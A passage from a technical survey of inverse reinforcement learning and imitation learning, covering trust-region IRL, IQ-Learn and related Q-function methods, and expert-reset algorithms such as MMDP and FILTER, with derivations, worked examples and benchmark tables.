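PIRO's results changed little when Chen and colleagues varied the target between 0.1 and 1. This is useful because the original guarantee no longer applies and users must set the target by trial and error. The method still depends on a stable policy optimiser, and its reward steps need fresh trajectories from the learner.

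### Correcting the reward to fit the policy

Diwan and colleagues let the policy fall short of the proposed reward, then work out which reward it is exactly optimal for. Their method starts with a policy π_old that is soft-optimal for the current reward r_old. It proposes a new reward r_new and looks for the best policy that stays near π_old:

maximise over π: return under r_new + entropy − η × KL(π, π_old)

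KL is the relative entropy of the new policy from the old one, averaged over the states the new policy visits, and η is the weight that keeps it within the permitted distance. KL is the average of log π − log π_old, and entropy is the average of −log π. Collecting terms and dividing by 1 + η turns this into an ordinary soft problem with the reward

(r_new + η log π_old) / (1 + η)

From the soft Bellman equation, log π_old is r_old plus γE[V(s′)] − V(s). That last part is potential shaping, which doesn't affect the policy, so the new policy is also soft-optimal for

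(r_new + η r_old) / (1 + η)

This reward lies between the old one and the proposed one. The algorithm stores it instead of the proposed one, so the next round begins with a reward and policy that match.

For example, suppose an agent makes one choice between two actions, both with a reward of zero, and picks each half the time. The proposal raises the first action's reward to 2, for which a soft-optimal agent would choose it 88% of the time. With η = 3, the policy update raises that probability only to 62%. This is the soft-optimal policy for a reward of 0.5, so the algorithm stores 0.5 instead of 2. Because the policy is already soft-optimal for each stored reward, the reward can't get ahead of the policy as it did in the 29-round example.

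The proposal moves the old reward part of the way towards β × log(expert's visits/learner's visits), where β sets the strength of the matching. Diwan and colleagues prove that this direction always improves the dual objective. The method therefore keeps the nested algorithm's monotonic progress, as long as the visit ratio is exact and the policy is the best one within its limit. Finding that policy is still a reinforcement learning problem, but only a local one.

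In practice, a classifier estimates the ratio. The reward depends on all past classifiers, so the program keeps a buffer of recent ones. The best-performing version also enforces the limit separately in every state, which departs slightly from the theory.

Diwan and colleagues ran 20 seeds on each of eight tasks, including a four-legged robot and a humanoid. They scaled the scores so that the expert's is 1 and averaged the middle half of the runs:

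| Method | Aggregate score |
|---|---|
| Trust region IRL | 0.788 |
| Trust region IRL with a fixed penalty weight | 0.629 |
| GAIL | 0.330 |
| LSIQ (a successor to IQ-Learn) | 0.180 |
| AIRL | 0.169 |

The paper's headline figure, a 2.4-fold improvement, is 0.788 divided by GAIL's 0.330. The comparison doesn't include ML-IRL or PIRO, so it can't show which of the newer methods is best.

The tests that remove parts of the method are more informative than the headline result. GAIL did poorly with the same policy optimiser, and so did trust region IRL without its reward correction, which suggests that the correction produces much of the gain. Trust region IRL also performed steadily across the whole range of classifier-to-policy ratios that disrupted GAIL's performance.

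Diwan and colleagues also carried out the strict test of training a new policy on the final reward, using a version whose reward is linear in learned features:

| Task | Trust region IRL: original policy, new policy | AIRL: original policy, new policy |
|---|---|---|
| Point maze | 1.03, 0.98 | 0.45, 0.35 |
| Ant | 0.91, 0.63 | 0.59, 0.10 |
| Half-Cheetah | 0.83, 0.70 | 0.39, 0.08 |
| Hopper | 0.49, 0.36 | 0.68, 0.12 |

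AIRL's rewards mostly worked only with the policies trained alongside them. Trust region IRL's rewards worked much better with new policies, though on Ant the new policy still scored nearly a third lower than the original.

The method needs a moderate amount of computation per interaction. With a buffer of 100 classifiers, it took 82 seconds per million steps on Ant, compared with 51 for GAIL. Training for 30 million steps took about 41 minutes in a fast parallel simulator, but would take 17 days on a physical robot running at 20 steps per second. Averaged over all the tasks, the method used 7.6 gigabytes of graphics memory, compared with 1.1 for GAIL. A very loose limit on the permitted distance can prevent convergence, and a very tight one can make training prohibitively slow.

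### Guarantees for neural-network rewards

In *Understanding Inverse Reinforcement Learning Under Overparameterization*, Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) prove that, for very wide networks, a neural-network reward ends up at the best likelihood rather than a local optimum, which none of the results above guarantees. They also drop the assumption that the learner knows the exact Q-values. In each round, their single-loop algorithm uses one transition to make a small correction to a Q-network, takes the softmax of the Q-values as the new policy, and updates the reward as ML-IRL does.

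The proof relies on a known property of wide two-layer networks. As the width grows, training moves each weight so little that the network's output is nearly linear in its weights. The objective is then nearly concave in the reward's weights, as it is for a linear reward, so a point with zero gradient is close to the global maximum.

The guaranteed rate is slow. After K rounds, the bound on the policy's error is proportional to K^(−1/8), plus a term that disappears only as the width goes to infinity, so halving the first part takes 256 times as many rounds. Zhang and colleagues also analyse a nested version that makes two Q-network corrections in the first round, three in the second, and so on. To reach an error of ε, it needs on the order of ε⁻⁴ rounds and, because the corrections per round keep growing, about ε⁻⁸ corrections in total. The single loop needs ε⁻⁸ rounds with one correction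 each. By these bounds, it needs about as many Q-network corrections as the nested version and far more reward updates, each with a fresh learner trajectory. The bounds may be loose, but they don't support the idea that a single loop always needs less computation.

"Global optimality" here refers to the likelihood. Zhang and colleagues' finite-data guarantee only limits how far the likelihood falls short of its best value, although they describe their result as recovering the true reward. The guarantee also assumes that the reward for one action is known, much as Hotz and Miller's method does for its anchor action.

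Their experiments don't test the theorem directly, because they use ordinary networks with 64 units per layer and ten episodes of SAC per reward update, nearly the same procedure as in 2022. With the same expert data, the newer version scored 5,182 on Walker and 5,075 on Half-Cheetah, compared with ML-IRL's best 2022 scores of 4,505 and 4,473. Both differences are larger than any gap between ML-IRL and f-IRL in the 2022 table. With the same demonstrations, f-IRL scored 4,572 on Ant in Zeng and colleagues' tests but 980 in Chen and colleagues'. Differences in tuning and training length can evidently outweigh differences between the algorithms, so a user choosing among single-loop methods should test them on their own problem and tune each with equal effort.

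## Learning a Q-function in place of a reward

Single-loop methods store a reward and a policy separately, so the policy may not be optimal for the current reward. *IQ-Learn* (Garg, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2021) avoids this by storing only a soft Q-function and computing both from it. The policy is the softmax of Q, and the reward comes from rearranging the soft Bellman equation.

### The inverse soft Bellman operator

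Finding Q for a known reward can take hundreds of sweeps. In the other direction there is nothing to solve:

r(s,a) = Q(s,a) − γ E[V(s′)]

The right-hand side is the inverse soft Bellman operator. It takes a table of Q-values and returns the reward that would produce them, which requires one average over next states. *Beyond Imitation* (2025) works with deterministic transitions and γ = 1, so it doesn't need the average, and the reward is Q(s,a) − V(s′).

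Suppose Q(s,a) = 2, γ = 0.9, and the action leads to a state with two available actions, each with a Q-value of 1. The soft value of that state is log(2e) = 1.693, so the implied reward is 2 − 0.9 × 1.693 = 0.48. If both Q-values in that state were 0, its soft value would be 0.693, and the same Q(s,a) of 2 would imply a reward of 1.38.

For a fixed policy π, the operator is one-to-one. Define V^π(s) as the average of Q(s,a) − log π(a|s) over the policy's actions, and let P hold the chances of moving from each state-action pair to each other pair under π. Written as vectors, the equation becomes

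r − log π = (I − γP)(Q − log π)

The matrix I − γP is invertible whenever γ is below 1, so each reward corresponds to exactly one Q-function. This also holds when π is the softmax of Q, and so changes with Q, because the soft Bellman equation has exactly one solution for each reward. Searching over all Q-functions is therefore equivalent to searching over all rewards.

### From two players to one function

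Garg and colleagues start from the same two-player problem as GAIL:

maximise over r, minimise over π: E_expert[Σ γᵗ r] − E_π[Σ γᵗ r] − H(π) − ψ(r)

H is the policy's discounted entropy, and ψ is a penalty on the reward, known as the regulariser. The learner's part of this expression is its total reward plus entropy. After substituting the inverse operator for r, the learner's average reward plus entropy in each state is V^π(s) − γE[V^π(s′)]. Summed along a trajectory, these terms cancel except for V^π at the starting state. This leaves

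E_expert[Σ γᵗ (Q(s,a) − γ E[V^π(s′)])] − E[V^π(s₀)] − ψ

Apart from the penalty, this is the likelihood objective from the derivation of maximum-entropy IRL, with Q in place of the reward.

The policy now appears only inside V^π, which equals log Σₐ exp Q(s,a) minus the relative entropy of π from the softmax of Q. A larger V^π makes the expression smaller, so the minimising player picks the softmax policy, where the relative entropy is zero. This answer is a formula and needs no training. The remaining problem has one unknown:

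maximise over Q: E_expert[Σ γᵗ φ(Q(s,a) − γ E[V(s′)])] − E[V(s₀)]

Here φ(x) is x minus the penalty on a reward of x, and V is again the log-sum-exp. Any change to Q changes both the reward and the policy, so the policy is always optimal for the current reward.

If Q is a table and φ never decreases, this objective is concave and gradient ascent can reach its maximum. The usual choice, φ(x) = x − x²/(4α), decreases once the reward x exceeds 2α, so the objective may not be concave in that region. Garg and colleagues prove that the two-player problem still has a unique solution. When Q is a neural network, the objective may not be concave in the network's weights, even if it is concave in Q.

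### What the regulariser does

Without the penalty, IQ-Learn would be behavioural cloning. Kang shows this by applying the same cancellation to the expert's trajectories, which turns the objective into the average of Q(s,a) − V(s), the log-probability of the expert's action. Adding any function of the state to Q leaves that average unchanged. Therefore, only the penalty makes the objective depend on the dynamics and determines which of the rewards with the same softmax policy is chosen.

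Garg and colleagues consider a cap on the reward's size, a limit on how sharply it can change, and a penalty on its square. These correspond to measuring the distance between the expert's and the learner's visits by total variation, Wasserstein-1 and chi-squared, respectively. Most of their experiments use the squared penalty.

Its effect is easy to compute for the expert who makes a single decision and picks the first of two actions 80% of the time. With no later decisions, Q equals the reward.

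| α (larger means a weaker penalty) | Reward for first action | Reward for second action | Learner's chance of the first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.15 | −0.60 | 68% |
| 5 | 0.25 | −1.01 | 78% |
| Limit as the penalty vanishes | 0.28 | −1.11 | 80% |

Without a penalty, rewards of 1.39 and 0 would fit the expert perfectly, and so would 101.39 and 100. Adding a very weak penalty yields the pair whose average under the expert is zero. A stronger penalty also shrinks the difference between the two rewards, which moves the learner away from the expert. Kang points out that the penalty selects for small rewards, so the result is not evidence of what the expert valued.

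### The algorithm, and the return of the policy network

With a modest number of discrete actions, IQ-Learn takes fewer than 15 extra lines on top of an existing soft Q-learning program:

```
repeat:
    run the softmax policy and store its transitions
    draw half a batch from the demonstrations, half from stored transitions
    compute V(s) and V(s′) by log-sum-exp
    reward ← Q(s,a) − γV(s′) on the demonstrations
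    loss ← −average φ(reward) + average of (V(s) − γV(s′)) on the batch
    take one gradient step on Q
```

The last term of the loss replaces V(s₀). The same cancellation makes the average of V(s) − γV(s′) along any policy's discounted trajectories equal to (1 − γ) times the average of V(s₀). Garg and colleagues preferred this version because training on starting states alone caused overfitting.

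An offline version trains only on the demonstrations. Its loss is the cloning loss plus a penalty, the average of (Q(s,a) − γV(s′))²/(4α). The squared term is a reward computed from one sampled next state, so the penalty is biased when transitions are random. On CartPole with a single demonstration, setting γ to zero, which removes the next state from the loss, made training unstable, and the learner's return declined.

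The offline version handles the tree with a million leaves as easily as cloning does, because it never places a reward at some other leaf that the learner would then have to find.

In continuous action spaces, the log-sum-exp becomes an integral that the program usually can't compute. IQ-Learn then trains a separate policy network with the soft actor-critic update and estimates V from that network's sampled actions. Training again alternates between two networks, but the policy network is easier to train than in ML-IRL or GAIL. It only has to match the softmax of the current Q in each state, because Q already accounts for later rewards.

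A poorly trained policy network still distorts the implied rewards. If its relative entropy from the softmax is 0.5 in every state, V^π is too low by 0.5 and, at γ = 0.99, every implied reward is too high by about 0.5.

### The 2021 results

Garg and colleagues tested the online version in MuJoCo with one demonstration per task. For comparison, the fifth column repeats the scores from Zeng and colleagues' rerun a year later.

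| Task | GAIL | ValueDICE | IQ-Learn | IQ-Learn, later rerun | Expert in the 2021 tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,253 | 3,312 | 3,546 | 2,981 | 3,533 |
| Half-Cheetah | 3,080 | 3,836 | 5,077 | 4,176 | 5,098 |
| Walker | 4,014 | 3,843 | 5,134 | 3,961 | 5,275 |
| Ant | 2,299 | 1,806 | 4,363 | not reproduced | 4,700 |
| Humanoid | 233 | 645 | 5,227 | not reproduced | 5,313 |

The rerun scores are 16 to 23% lower. But on Ant, the later comparison was unfair to IQ-Learn because it measured the original score against a stronger expert's score of 5,926. IQ-Learn reached 93% of its own expert's score, while the best version of ML-IRL reached 84% of its expert's.

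On Atari games, with 20 demonstrations, IQ-Learn scored 19 on Pong (the expert scored 21) and 320 on Breakout (the expert scored 376), and it converged in about 300,000 steps. It was further behind the expert on BeamRider, with 3,025 against 4,295. GAIL and ValueDICE were still close to random play after a million steps.

Only one of the experiments compared IQ-Learn's running time with that of a nested method. On a small grid with a known transition table, IQ-Learn found rewards similar to those of maximum-entropy IRL and ran more than three times faster, because it skipped the backward pass that computes soft values. The inner loop takes little compute on such a grid, so we can't infer from this result how much time IQ-Learn would save on a robot.

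A three-state example shows how interacting with the environment can improve on cloning. The expert's only demonstration goes straight to a good state and stays there, but the same first action leads to a different state half the time. Cloning has no data on that state and learns the wrong action there, so it averaged 54 out of a possible 100. Online IQ-Learn scored 100 because it learned from its own transitions which action leads from that state to the good one.

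### Fixed rewards and distribution matching

*SQIL* (Reddy, Dragan and Levine, 2019), a simpler method that doesn't learn a reward, also scored 100 on that example. It puts the demonstrations in a replay buffer with a reward of 1, gives every transition the learner collects a reward of 0, and runs ordinary soft Q-learning on equal numbers of each. Training therefore takes about as much computation as one forward solve. The learner gets no reward in unfamiliar states, but Q-learning passes value back from the demonstrated states, so the learner learns to choose actions that return it to them.

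SQIL is closely related to IQ-Learn. SQIL's loss pushes the implied reward r towards 1 on demonstrations and towards 0 elsewhere. The demonstration term expands to (r − 1)² = r² − 2r + 1, which combines a squared penalty with a term that raises the expert's reward. Reddy and colleagues show that adding a penalty on V(s₀) makes the gradient proportional to that of a regularised form of behavioural cloning. They trace that form to Piot and colleagues' 2014 work, so penalising the reward implied by a Q-function predates both SQIL and IQ-Learn.

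SQIL outperformed cloning and was competitive with GAIL on tasks that included image-based games. But as the learner improves, expert-like transitions also enter the buffer with a reward of 0. If half the copies of a transition have a reward of 1 and half have 0, its effective reward is 0.5. Reddy and colleagues found that this did no harm if they stopped training when the loss levelled off. Garg and colleagues object that the target keeps shifting with the sampling, so the method has no fixed point and can become unstable near convergence.

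ValueDICE (Kostrikov, Nachum and Tompson, 2019, *Imitation Learning via Off-Policy Distribution Matching*) also learns a Q-function, but does so by minimising the relative entropy between the learner's and the expert's state-action visits. A change of variables removes the need for fresh learner trajectories. However, *Non-Adversarial Imitation Learning and its Connections to Adversarial Methods* (2020) notes that ValueDICE still has to solve a two-player problem. *SoftDICE for Imitation Learning* (Sun, Mahajan and colleagues, 2021) explains that gradients from small batches are biased because the objective contains the logarithm of an average. More seriously, *Rethinking ValueDice* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2022) showed that the offline version can reduce to behavioural cloning, that cloning with weight decay performs nearly as well, and that the offline version fails when the demonstrations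 skip time steps.

### Keeping the implied reward within bounds

The theory of IQ-Learn penalises rewards only on the expert's data. In the continuous-control experiments, the implementation also penalised them on the learner's data, because this made training more stable. Al-Hafez, Tateo and colleagues (2023) explained why this improves stability in *LS-IQ*.

Suppose the learner visits some state-action pair 100 times as often as the expert. With an expert-only penalty and α = 0.5, the best reward for that pair is 1 minus the ratio of learner to expert visits, which is −99. If the expert never goes there, it has no lower limit. With the penalty spread equally over both sets of data, the best reward is

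r = (1/c) × (expert visits − learner visits) / (expert visits + learner visits)

where c is the strength of the penalty. At c = 1, this gives −0.98, and no reward can fall outside the range from −1 to 1.

Completing the square shows that, at c = 1, the new objective pushes implied rewards towards +1 on expert data and −1 on learner data. IQ-Learn with this penalty is therefore close to SQIL with different constants, and c sets the scale of the Q-values. The penalty now also depends on the policy, so the softmax of Q no longer exactly solves the inner minimisation. Al-Hafez and colleagues added a network to correct this, but it made little difference in their tests.

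LS-IQ also corrects a fault in how IQ-Learn handles endings. IQ-Learn's code assigns zero value to any state that ends the episode, such as a fall. If the learner's rewards are near −1, ending the episode then has a higher value than continuing. LS-IQ instead treats the final reward as if it repeated forever, which at γ = 0.99 gives an ending a value of −100 for the learner and +100 for the expert. In a navigation task where entering a red zone ended the episode, the agent did not reach the goal consistently with IQ-Learn's treatment of endings, but the corrected version solved the task.

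The change that helped LS-IQ most was a heuristic that sets the target Q-value of every expert state-action pair to its maximum, here 100, and clips other targets to the possible range. This stabilises training, and LS-IQ matched or beat GAIL, SQIL and IQ-Learn across six locomotion tasks. But because every expert action gets the same target, Q contains less information about which parts of the demonstration mattered, which makes a reward harder to recover.

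In *RIZE*, Karimi and Ebadzadeh (2025) dispute the fixed targets. Their method lets the two targets adapt during training and learns a distribution of returns instead of a single Q-value. With three or ten demonstrations, it was the only method to reach expert level on Humanoid, and IQ-Learn was a stronger baseline than LS-IQ. But their main comparison plots only the top 25% of episode returns, which can hide frequent failures. On Ant, versions with only one adaptive target gradually got worse during training, so stability still depends on details of the penalty.

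Moulin, Neu and Viano (2025), in *Inverse Q-Learning Done Right*, find a problem with the step that made IQ-Learn attractive, which was to replace the policy with the best one for a given Q. Without the entropy bonus and the penalty, that policy always takes the highest-valued action, and a tiny change in Q can switch it to another action. The single objective is then no longer smooth, which is why IQ-Learn relies so heavily on regularisation. Their algorithm, SPOIL, keeps the policy separate from Q. In each round it changes the policy only slightly, but sets Q to whichever function best separates the expert's actions from the learner's on the demonstrated states.

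SPOIL comes with the first guarantees for methods that learn a Q-function from expert data. They cover any expert, however complicated, provided that every policy's Q-function is a linear combination of known features. A version for other function classes needs more data. The theory bounds the gap between the learned policy's return and the expert's, but does not cover recovering the expert's reward. SPOIL never interacts with the environment, but it can need many rounds. With four actions and γ = 0.99, the bound requires about 69 million rounds to guarantee a gap of at most a tenth of the range of possible returns. A neural-network version performed about as well as IQ-Learn on CartPole, Acrobot and LunarLander.

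### Inside a learned world model

IQ-Learn's objective has also been used with world models, networks that predict what will happen next. Such models usually include a network that predicts the reward, but imitation learning has no recorded rewards to train it on. *Reward-free World Models for Online Imitation Learning* (Li, Huang and Su, 2025) leaves that network out. Its system, IQ-MPC, compresses each observation into a short vector, predicts the next vector, and trains a Q-function on these vectors with the IQ-Learn loss. At each decision, a planner tries short action sequences in the model and scores them with rewards that the inverse operator computes from Q.

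This puts a small forward search back into every decision, but the search runs inside the model and needs no extra environment interaction. In tests on locomotion, simulated muscles and robot manipulation, IQ-MPC outperformed earlier online imitation methods. Training still became unstable on some tasks when Q separated expert from learner so well that the policy stopped improving, as happens in GAIL when the classifier is too accurate. A penalty on sharp changes in Q fixed this. IQ-MPC also computes the starting-value term directly from the expert's first states, which IQ-Learn had avoided, and this made its Q-estimates steadier.

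### Preferences mixed with dynamics

A Q-value depends on both what the expert wants and where actions lead. In the opening example, an action with Q = 2 had a reward of 0.48. Suppose the alternative action has Q = 1.5, so the expert picks the first action 62% of the time. If the environment changes so that the first action leads to the state whose Q-values are 0, its reward is still 0.48, but its correct Q-value falls to 1.10. The expert would then pick it only 40% of the time, while the old Q-function would still give 62%.

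The same arithmetic supports Swamy and colleagues' concern about demonstrations from two environments. One reward can explain both sets of demonstrations, but the corresponding Q-value is 2 in one environment and 1.10 in the other. A single Q-function that doesn't take the environment as an input can't output both values.

Garg and colleagues acknowledge that this dependence on dynamics prevents simple transfer. They suggest training an explicit reward network on the rewards that Q implies. But many rewards fit equally well, and the network would learn whichever one the penalty favors. IQ-Learn also has a variant for rewards that depend only on the state, which leaves fewer possible rewards.

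Zeng and colleagues add that IQ-Learn's Q-function doesn't strictly satisfy the soft Bellman equation. Taken literally, this is only partly right, because any Q-function satisfies the equation exactly for the reward it implies, as Kang explains. The errors come from using one sampled next state instead of the average, or a policy network instead of the softmax. The objection is stronger if the user wants a reward of a particular form, such as a weighted sum of ten features. Most Q-functions imply a reward that no choice of ten weights can reproduce, so fitting the weights to that reward leaves an error in the Bellman equation. Methods that adjust the weights directly don't have this problem.

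None of this matters to someone who needs only a policy for the original environment. IQ-Learn remains a standard choice for that, and *How Can Reinforcement Learning Achieve Expert-level Placement?* (2026) uses it as the representative method for learning from demonstrations. The relevant comparison is with cloning. In 2021 tests with ten demonstrations per task, online IQ-Learn scored 3,529 on Hopper, compared with 1,345 for cloning, and 5,288 on Humanoid, compared with 2,057. IQ-Learn had the advantage of practising in the environment. Offline, where it can't practise, the case for it depends on how much the penalty improves on the cloning loss alone.

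## Starting the learner in states the expert visited

When a simulator can start from any chosen state, the learner can use the demonstrations as places to practise from as well as examples to imitate. Starting an episode in a state taken from a demonstration is called an expert reset. Swamy and colleagues compare it to having waypoints on the shortest path through a maze.

In the tree with a million leaves, a learner that starts at the root needs about 10.5 million interactions on average to find the rewarded leaf. Suppose instead that the program puts the learner one decision above the leaf where the expert finished, and that this leaf holds the reward. Two one-step episodes, one for each action, show which way to turn. The program then moves the start back by one decision. Two two-step episodes settle that turn, because the learner already knows the last one. After twenty such stages the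 learner can find its way from the root, and it has used 2 × (1 + 2 + … + 20) = 420 interactions. (If the outer loop puts the reward at some other leaf, this learner won't find it, but it only has to do as well as the expert, who doesn't find it either.)

### From the last step backwards

Moment Matching by Dynamic Programming (MMDP) extends this procedure to random environments and unknown rewards. It adapts a 2003 method for known rewards, Policy Search by Dynamic Programming (PSDP). MMDP learns one policy for each step of the episode, beginning with the last:

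```
for t = H, H−1, …, 1:
    repeat for many episodes:
        set the simulator to a state the expert visited at step t
        take one random action
        follow the policies already found for steps t+1 to H
    choose the policy for step t that does best against the expert's actions,
        under whichever reward makes the difference look largest
```

To judge a candidate policy for step t, the program compares the total reward after the expert's action with the total reward after the candidate's action. In both cases, the policies already found choose the remaining actions in the episode. Because the first actions are random, one batch contains examples of every action, and the program can reweight it to evaluate any candidate without further interaction. The learner never has to search through whole sequences of actions.

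MMDP picks a new reward at every step, so it produces a policy but no single reward to reuse. Swamy and colleagues also give a version in which an outer loop proposes one reward at a time for whole episodes, which takes N times as much work.

Each stage needs on the order of H³A²/ε² interactions, times a logarithmic term. Up to H rewards add up in an episode, and the reweighting can multiply the sum by A, so a single estimate can be off by about H × A. Averaging reduces the error to ε after roughly (HA/ε)² episodes of up to H steps each. With A = 2 and ε = 0.1, and leaving out constants and the logarithm:

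| Horizon | One stage of MMDP | All H stages | A^H, the worst case without expert resets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 3.2 million | 64 million | 1.0 million |
| 50 | 50 million | 2.5 billion | 1.1 quadrillion |

At the shorter horizon, the bound is worse than trying every path. For a single stage, it becomes better at a horizon of about 23. The logarithm depends on how many policies and rewards the program considers. In the tree, it would multiply MMDP's figures by about 28 at H = 20 and 69 at H = 50, but the advantage at long horizons would remain.

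The performance guarantee for ε = 0.1 is less clear. Swamy and colleagues measure the error per step, and their theorem bounds the performance gap at 0.1 × H² for an error of 0.1. At H = 20 that is 40, the full range of possible returns when rewards lie between −1 and 1, so the bound would guarantee nothing. However, in their proof they collect enough episodes to estimate the total reward, before dividing by H, to within ε. On that basis, the sampling error contributes only 0.1 × H to the gap, or 2 out of 40.

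### Practising compared with copying

Swamy and colleagues use a small example to show what MMDP can learn that behavioural cloning can't. The agent moves along three rows. At each step it can go up, go down or stay in its row, and the expert always stays in the centre. Suppose an episode has 50 steps and each step in the bottom row incurs a penalty of 1. The policy for the second step wrongly goes down 5% of the time, and all later policies keep the agent in whatever row it is in.

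For the first step, cloning copies the expert and stays in the centre. In 5% of episodes the agent then drops to the bottom row for 49 steps, so the average loss is 2.45. MMDP tests each first action together with the faulty policy that follows it. Going up first is safer because a slip from the top row only leads to the centre, so MMDP chooses it and has zero loss.

If the same 5% fault is in the first step instead, no earlier step can compensate for it. The later policies have trained only from the centre row, so they haven't learned to climb back up, and the agent loses about 2.5 on average. Yet the problem barely shows in training, because starts at the other 49 steps go perfectly. The average error per step is only 0.05/50, or 0.001. With 100 steps, the same average would allow a 10% fault in the first step and a loss of 10, so doubling the episode length quadruples the loss.

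The gap between expert and learner equals a sum over steps, where each term is the value lost by taking the learner's action in one of the expert's states and then following the learner's policy. With expert resets, each term can be as large as H times the training error at that step, so the gap can reach H² times the average error. Swamy and colleagues prove that it does in some problems, using an example with a cliff from which the agent can't return.

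The traditional analysis of cloning gives the same quadratic growth, but *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) shows that cloning can often avoid it by maximising the log-probability of the expert's actions. If the expert is deterministic, the learner can represent the expert's policy, and all steps share one set of parameters, the gap grows only linearly with the horizon. If the total reward has a fixed ceiling, the gap doesn't grow at all. In the paper's tests on a simulated walker and an Atari game, the gap stayed flat or shrank slightly as episodes got longer. Quadratic growth can remain when every step has its own policy, as in the three-row example, or when the expert acts randomly.

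A long horizon is therefore a weak reason to prefer expert resets over cloning. Expert resets are more useful when the learner will make mistakes that the demonstrations don't cover.

### A single policy for long episodes

MMDP would need a thousand policies for an episode of a thousand steps. No-Regret Moment Matching (NRMM) trains one policy for all the steps. Each practice episode begins at a random time t, in a state the expert visited at that time. The learner takes one random action, then follows its current policy to the end of the episode. The total reward from the random action onward is a sample of that action's Q-value.

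NRMM then fits the next policy to the samples from every round so far. This makes it a no-regret algorithm, meaning its average loss approaches that of the best fixed policy in hindsight. If it used only the latest samples, the policy could keep alternating between two solutions.

The reward update compares complete episodes from the ordinary starting state with complete demonstrations. Using the partial episodes that start in expert states would save interactions but make the comparison much noisier. By Swamy and colleagues' formulas, with 50 steps and independent rewards, its variance would be 2,450 times that of a single reward, instead of 100 times.

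NRMM has the same bound per round as one stage of MMDP, and the same quadratic gap. MMDP always finishes after H stages, but the theory doesn't fix the number of rounds for NRMM, which runs until its average error is small enough. After N rounds, that error has typically shrunk in proportion to 1/√N or log(N)/N.

### FILTER: mixing expert and ordinary starts

In the faulty-first-step example, ordinary starts would have exposed the fault at once, because every episode would pass through the first step. FILTER (Fast Inverted Loop Training via Expert Resets) therefore starts each episode in a state the expert visited with probability α, and in the usual way otherwise. Setting α to 1 gives NRMM, and setting it to 0 gives ordinary IRL.

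The bound for FILTER is the smaller of two quantities:

gap ≤ min(H² × error from expert starts, H × error from ordinary starts)

With H = 50 and errors of 0.001 and 0.02, the two halves of the bound are 2.5 and 1, so the gap is at most 1. This bound is less informative than it looks, because the error from ordinary starts is defined as the learner's worst-case gap divided by H, which makes the second half true almost by definition. Swamy and colleagues acknowledge that they can't prove much about the mixture, because a learner that does well on a mixture of two kinds of start may still do badly on one of them.

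The case for FILTER is mostly experimental. Swamy and colleagues tested it on three simulated walking robots, with 25 demonstrations each, and on two large mazes that a four-legged "ant" has to cross, with demonstrations from an existing dataset. Cloning alone matches the expert on the walking tasks with that many demonstrations, so they made those tasks harder by sometimes replacing the learner's action with a random one, which never happened to the expert. They compared FILTER with a much improved version of GAIL that always began from the usual starting states.

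Over 10 seeds, FILTER found good policies faster on four of the five tasks, counting only the interactions used to train the policy. On the walking tasks, α = 0.5 worked better than 1. Swamy and colleagues suggest that this is because a robot must learn to accelerate from rest before it can match the expert's gait, and starting in the expert's states skips that step. In the mazes, where exploration is the main difficulty, α = 1 worked best, and they recommend a higher α for harder exploration problems. A schedule that gradually changed α did no better than a fixed 0.5.

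In the mazes, FILTER and the improved GAIL began with 10,000 steps of cloning, and their policy optimiser kept pulling them towards the demonstrations, so their scores there reflect a combination of methods. The theory also doesn't usefully predict how many interactions are needed. Episodes could last 1,000 steps, and at that length the formula would require 400 billion interactions per round even with only two actions and ε = 0.1, while FILTER used 5,000.

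### When the learner can't do what the expert did

Swamy and colleagues assume that some policy available to the learner matches the expert everywhere. *Efficient Imitation Under Misspecification* (Espinosa-Dice, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) drops that assumption, which can fail in practice. For example, a human driver can read a traffic officer's hand signals that a car's software may not recognise, and a robot rarely has the same joints as the person who demonstrated the task.

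Under misspecification, some expert states are poor starting points for training. A humanoid robot might learn to land a backflip from the halfway point but be unable to get to that point itself. Other learners might reach an expert's state but be unable to continue from it. For example, a robot hand without a sense of touch might bring a peg to a hole but be unable to insert it.

Practice in unreachable states can even teach the wrong behaviour. Suppose that at the last step a robot's camera gives the same image in states X and Y, so the robot must choose the same action in both. Action 1 earns 1 in X and nothing in Y, and action 2 does the reverse. The expert, which has better sensors, visits Y in 60% of episodes and X in the rest. If the robot trains from the expert's states, it learns to pick action 2, which is right in 60% of those episodes. But if the robot can only reach X on its own,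 action 2 will earn it nothing, whereas training only from X would have taught it action 1, which earns 1 there.

*The Role of Environment Access in Agnostic Reinforcement Learning* (Krishnamurthy, Li and Sekhari, 2025) gives a two-step problem in which PSDP fails because of an unreachable start state, even though the learner's set of policies includes an optimal one. This can't happen if the start states are exactly the states visited by an expert the learner can copy, because copying the expert is then a good choice at every stage.

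No algorithm handles misspecification efficiently in every case. Espinosa-Dice and colleagues cite a lower bound under which a learner may need as many queries as there are policies to choose from, up to 2^H, even when it can ask for the exact value of any action under the expert's policy. A shortage of demonstrations isn't the obstacle, because their algorithm STILE makes near-optimal use of them. But STILE has to know which states each policy visits and compare every pair of policies. Policies with only 20 yes-or-no parameters form about 550 billion pairs.

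### How much the learner's limits cost

An affordable method therefore needs some assumption about the learner's policies. Write G(s,a) for the gain from taking action a in state s instead of following the current policy, with the current policy continuing afterwards. (The usual name for this is the advantage.) Espinosa-Dice and colleagues compare two averages over the expert's states:

shortfall = average of the largest G(s,a) in each state − largest average G that any one available policy achieves

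In the camera example, choosing the best action separately in X and Y would earn 1, while the best single action earns 0.6, so the shortfall at that step is 0.4. The reward-agnostic policy completeness error is the largest shortfall over all current policies and all rewards the outer loop might produce. It has to cover all these rewards because the ones that will come up aren't known in advance.

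Their algorithm, GUITAR, runs PSDP from the chosen start states in each round and then updates the reward. With unlimited demonstrations, its gap is at most

H × completeness error + H² × PSDP's error + H × √(log(number of rewards)/N)

With H = 50, a completeness error of 0.1, a PSDP error of 0.002, 1,000 rewards and 1,000 rounds, the three terms are 5, 5 and 4.2, out of a maximum possible return of 50. Only a more capable learner or different start states can reduce the first term. More interaction reduces the second, and more rounds reduce the third.

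The first term grows with H instead of H² because G already includes the later consequences of an action, so the bound counts each limitation only once. In this sense, practice near the expert's states is enough to avoid compounding errors, but only if the completeness error stays small as episodes get longer. If the learner's limits can ruin the rest of an episode at almost any step, the error itself can grow with H, and the term becomes quadratic again. Espinosa-Dice and colleagues acknowledge that their condition doesn't capture whether a policy can recover from its mistakes. The condition is also a worst case over all policies and rewards, so nobody can compute it for a neural network.

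### Choosing better start states

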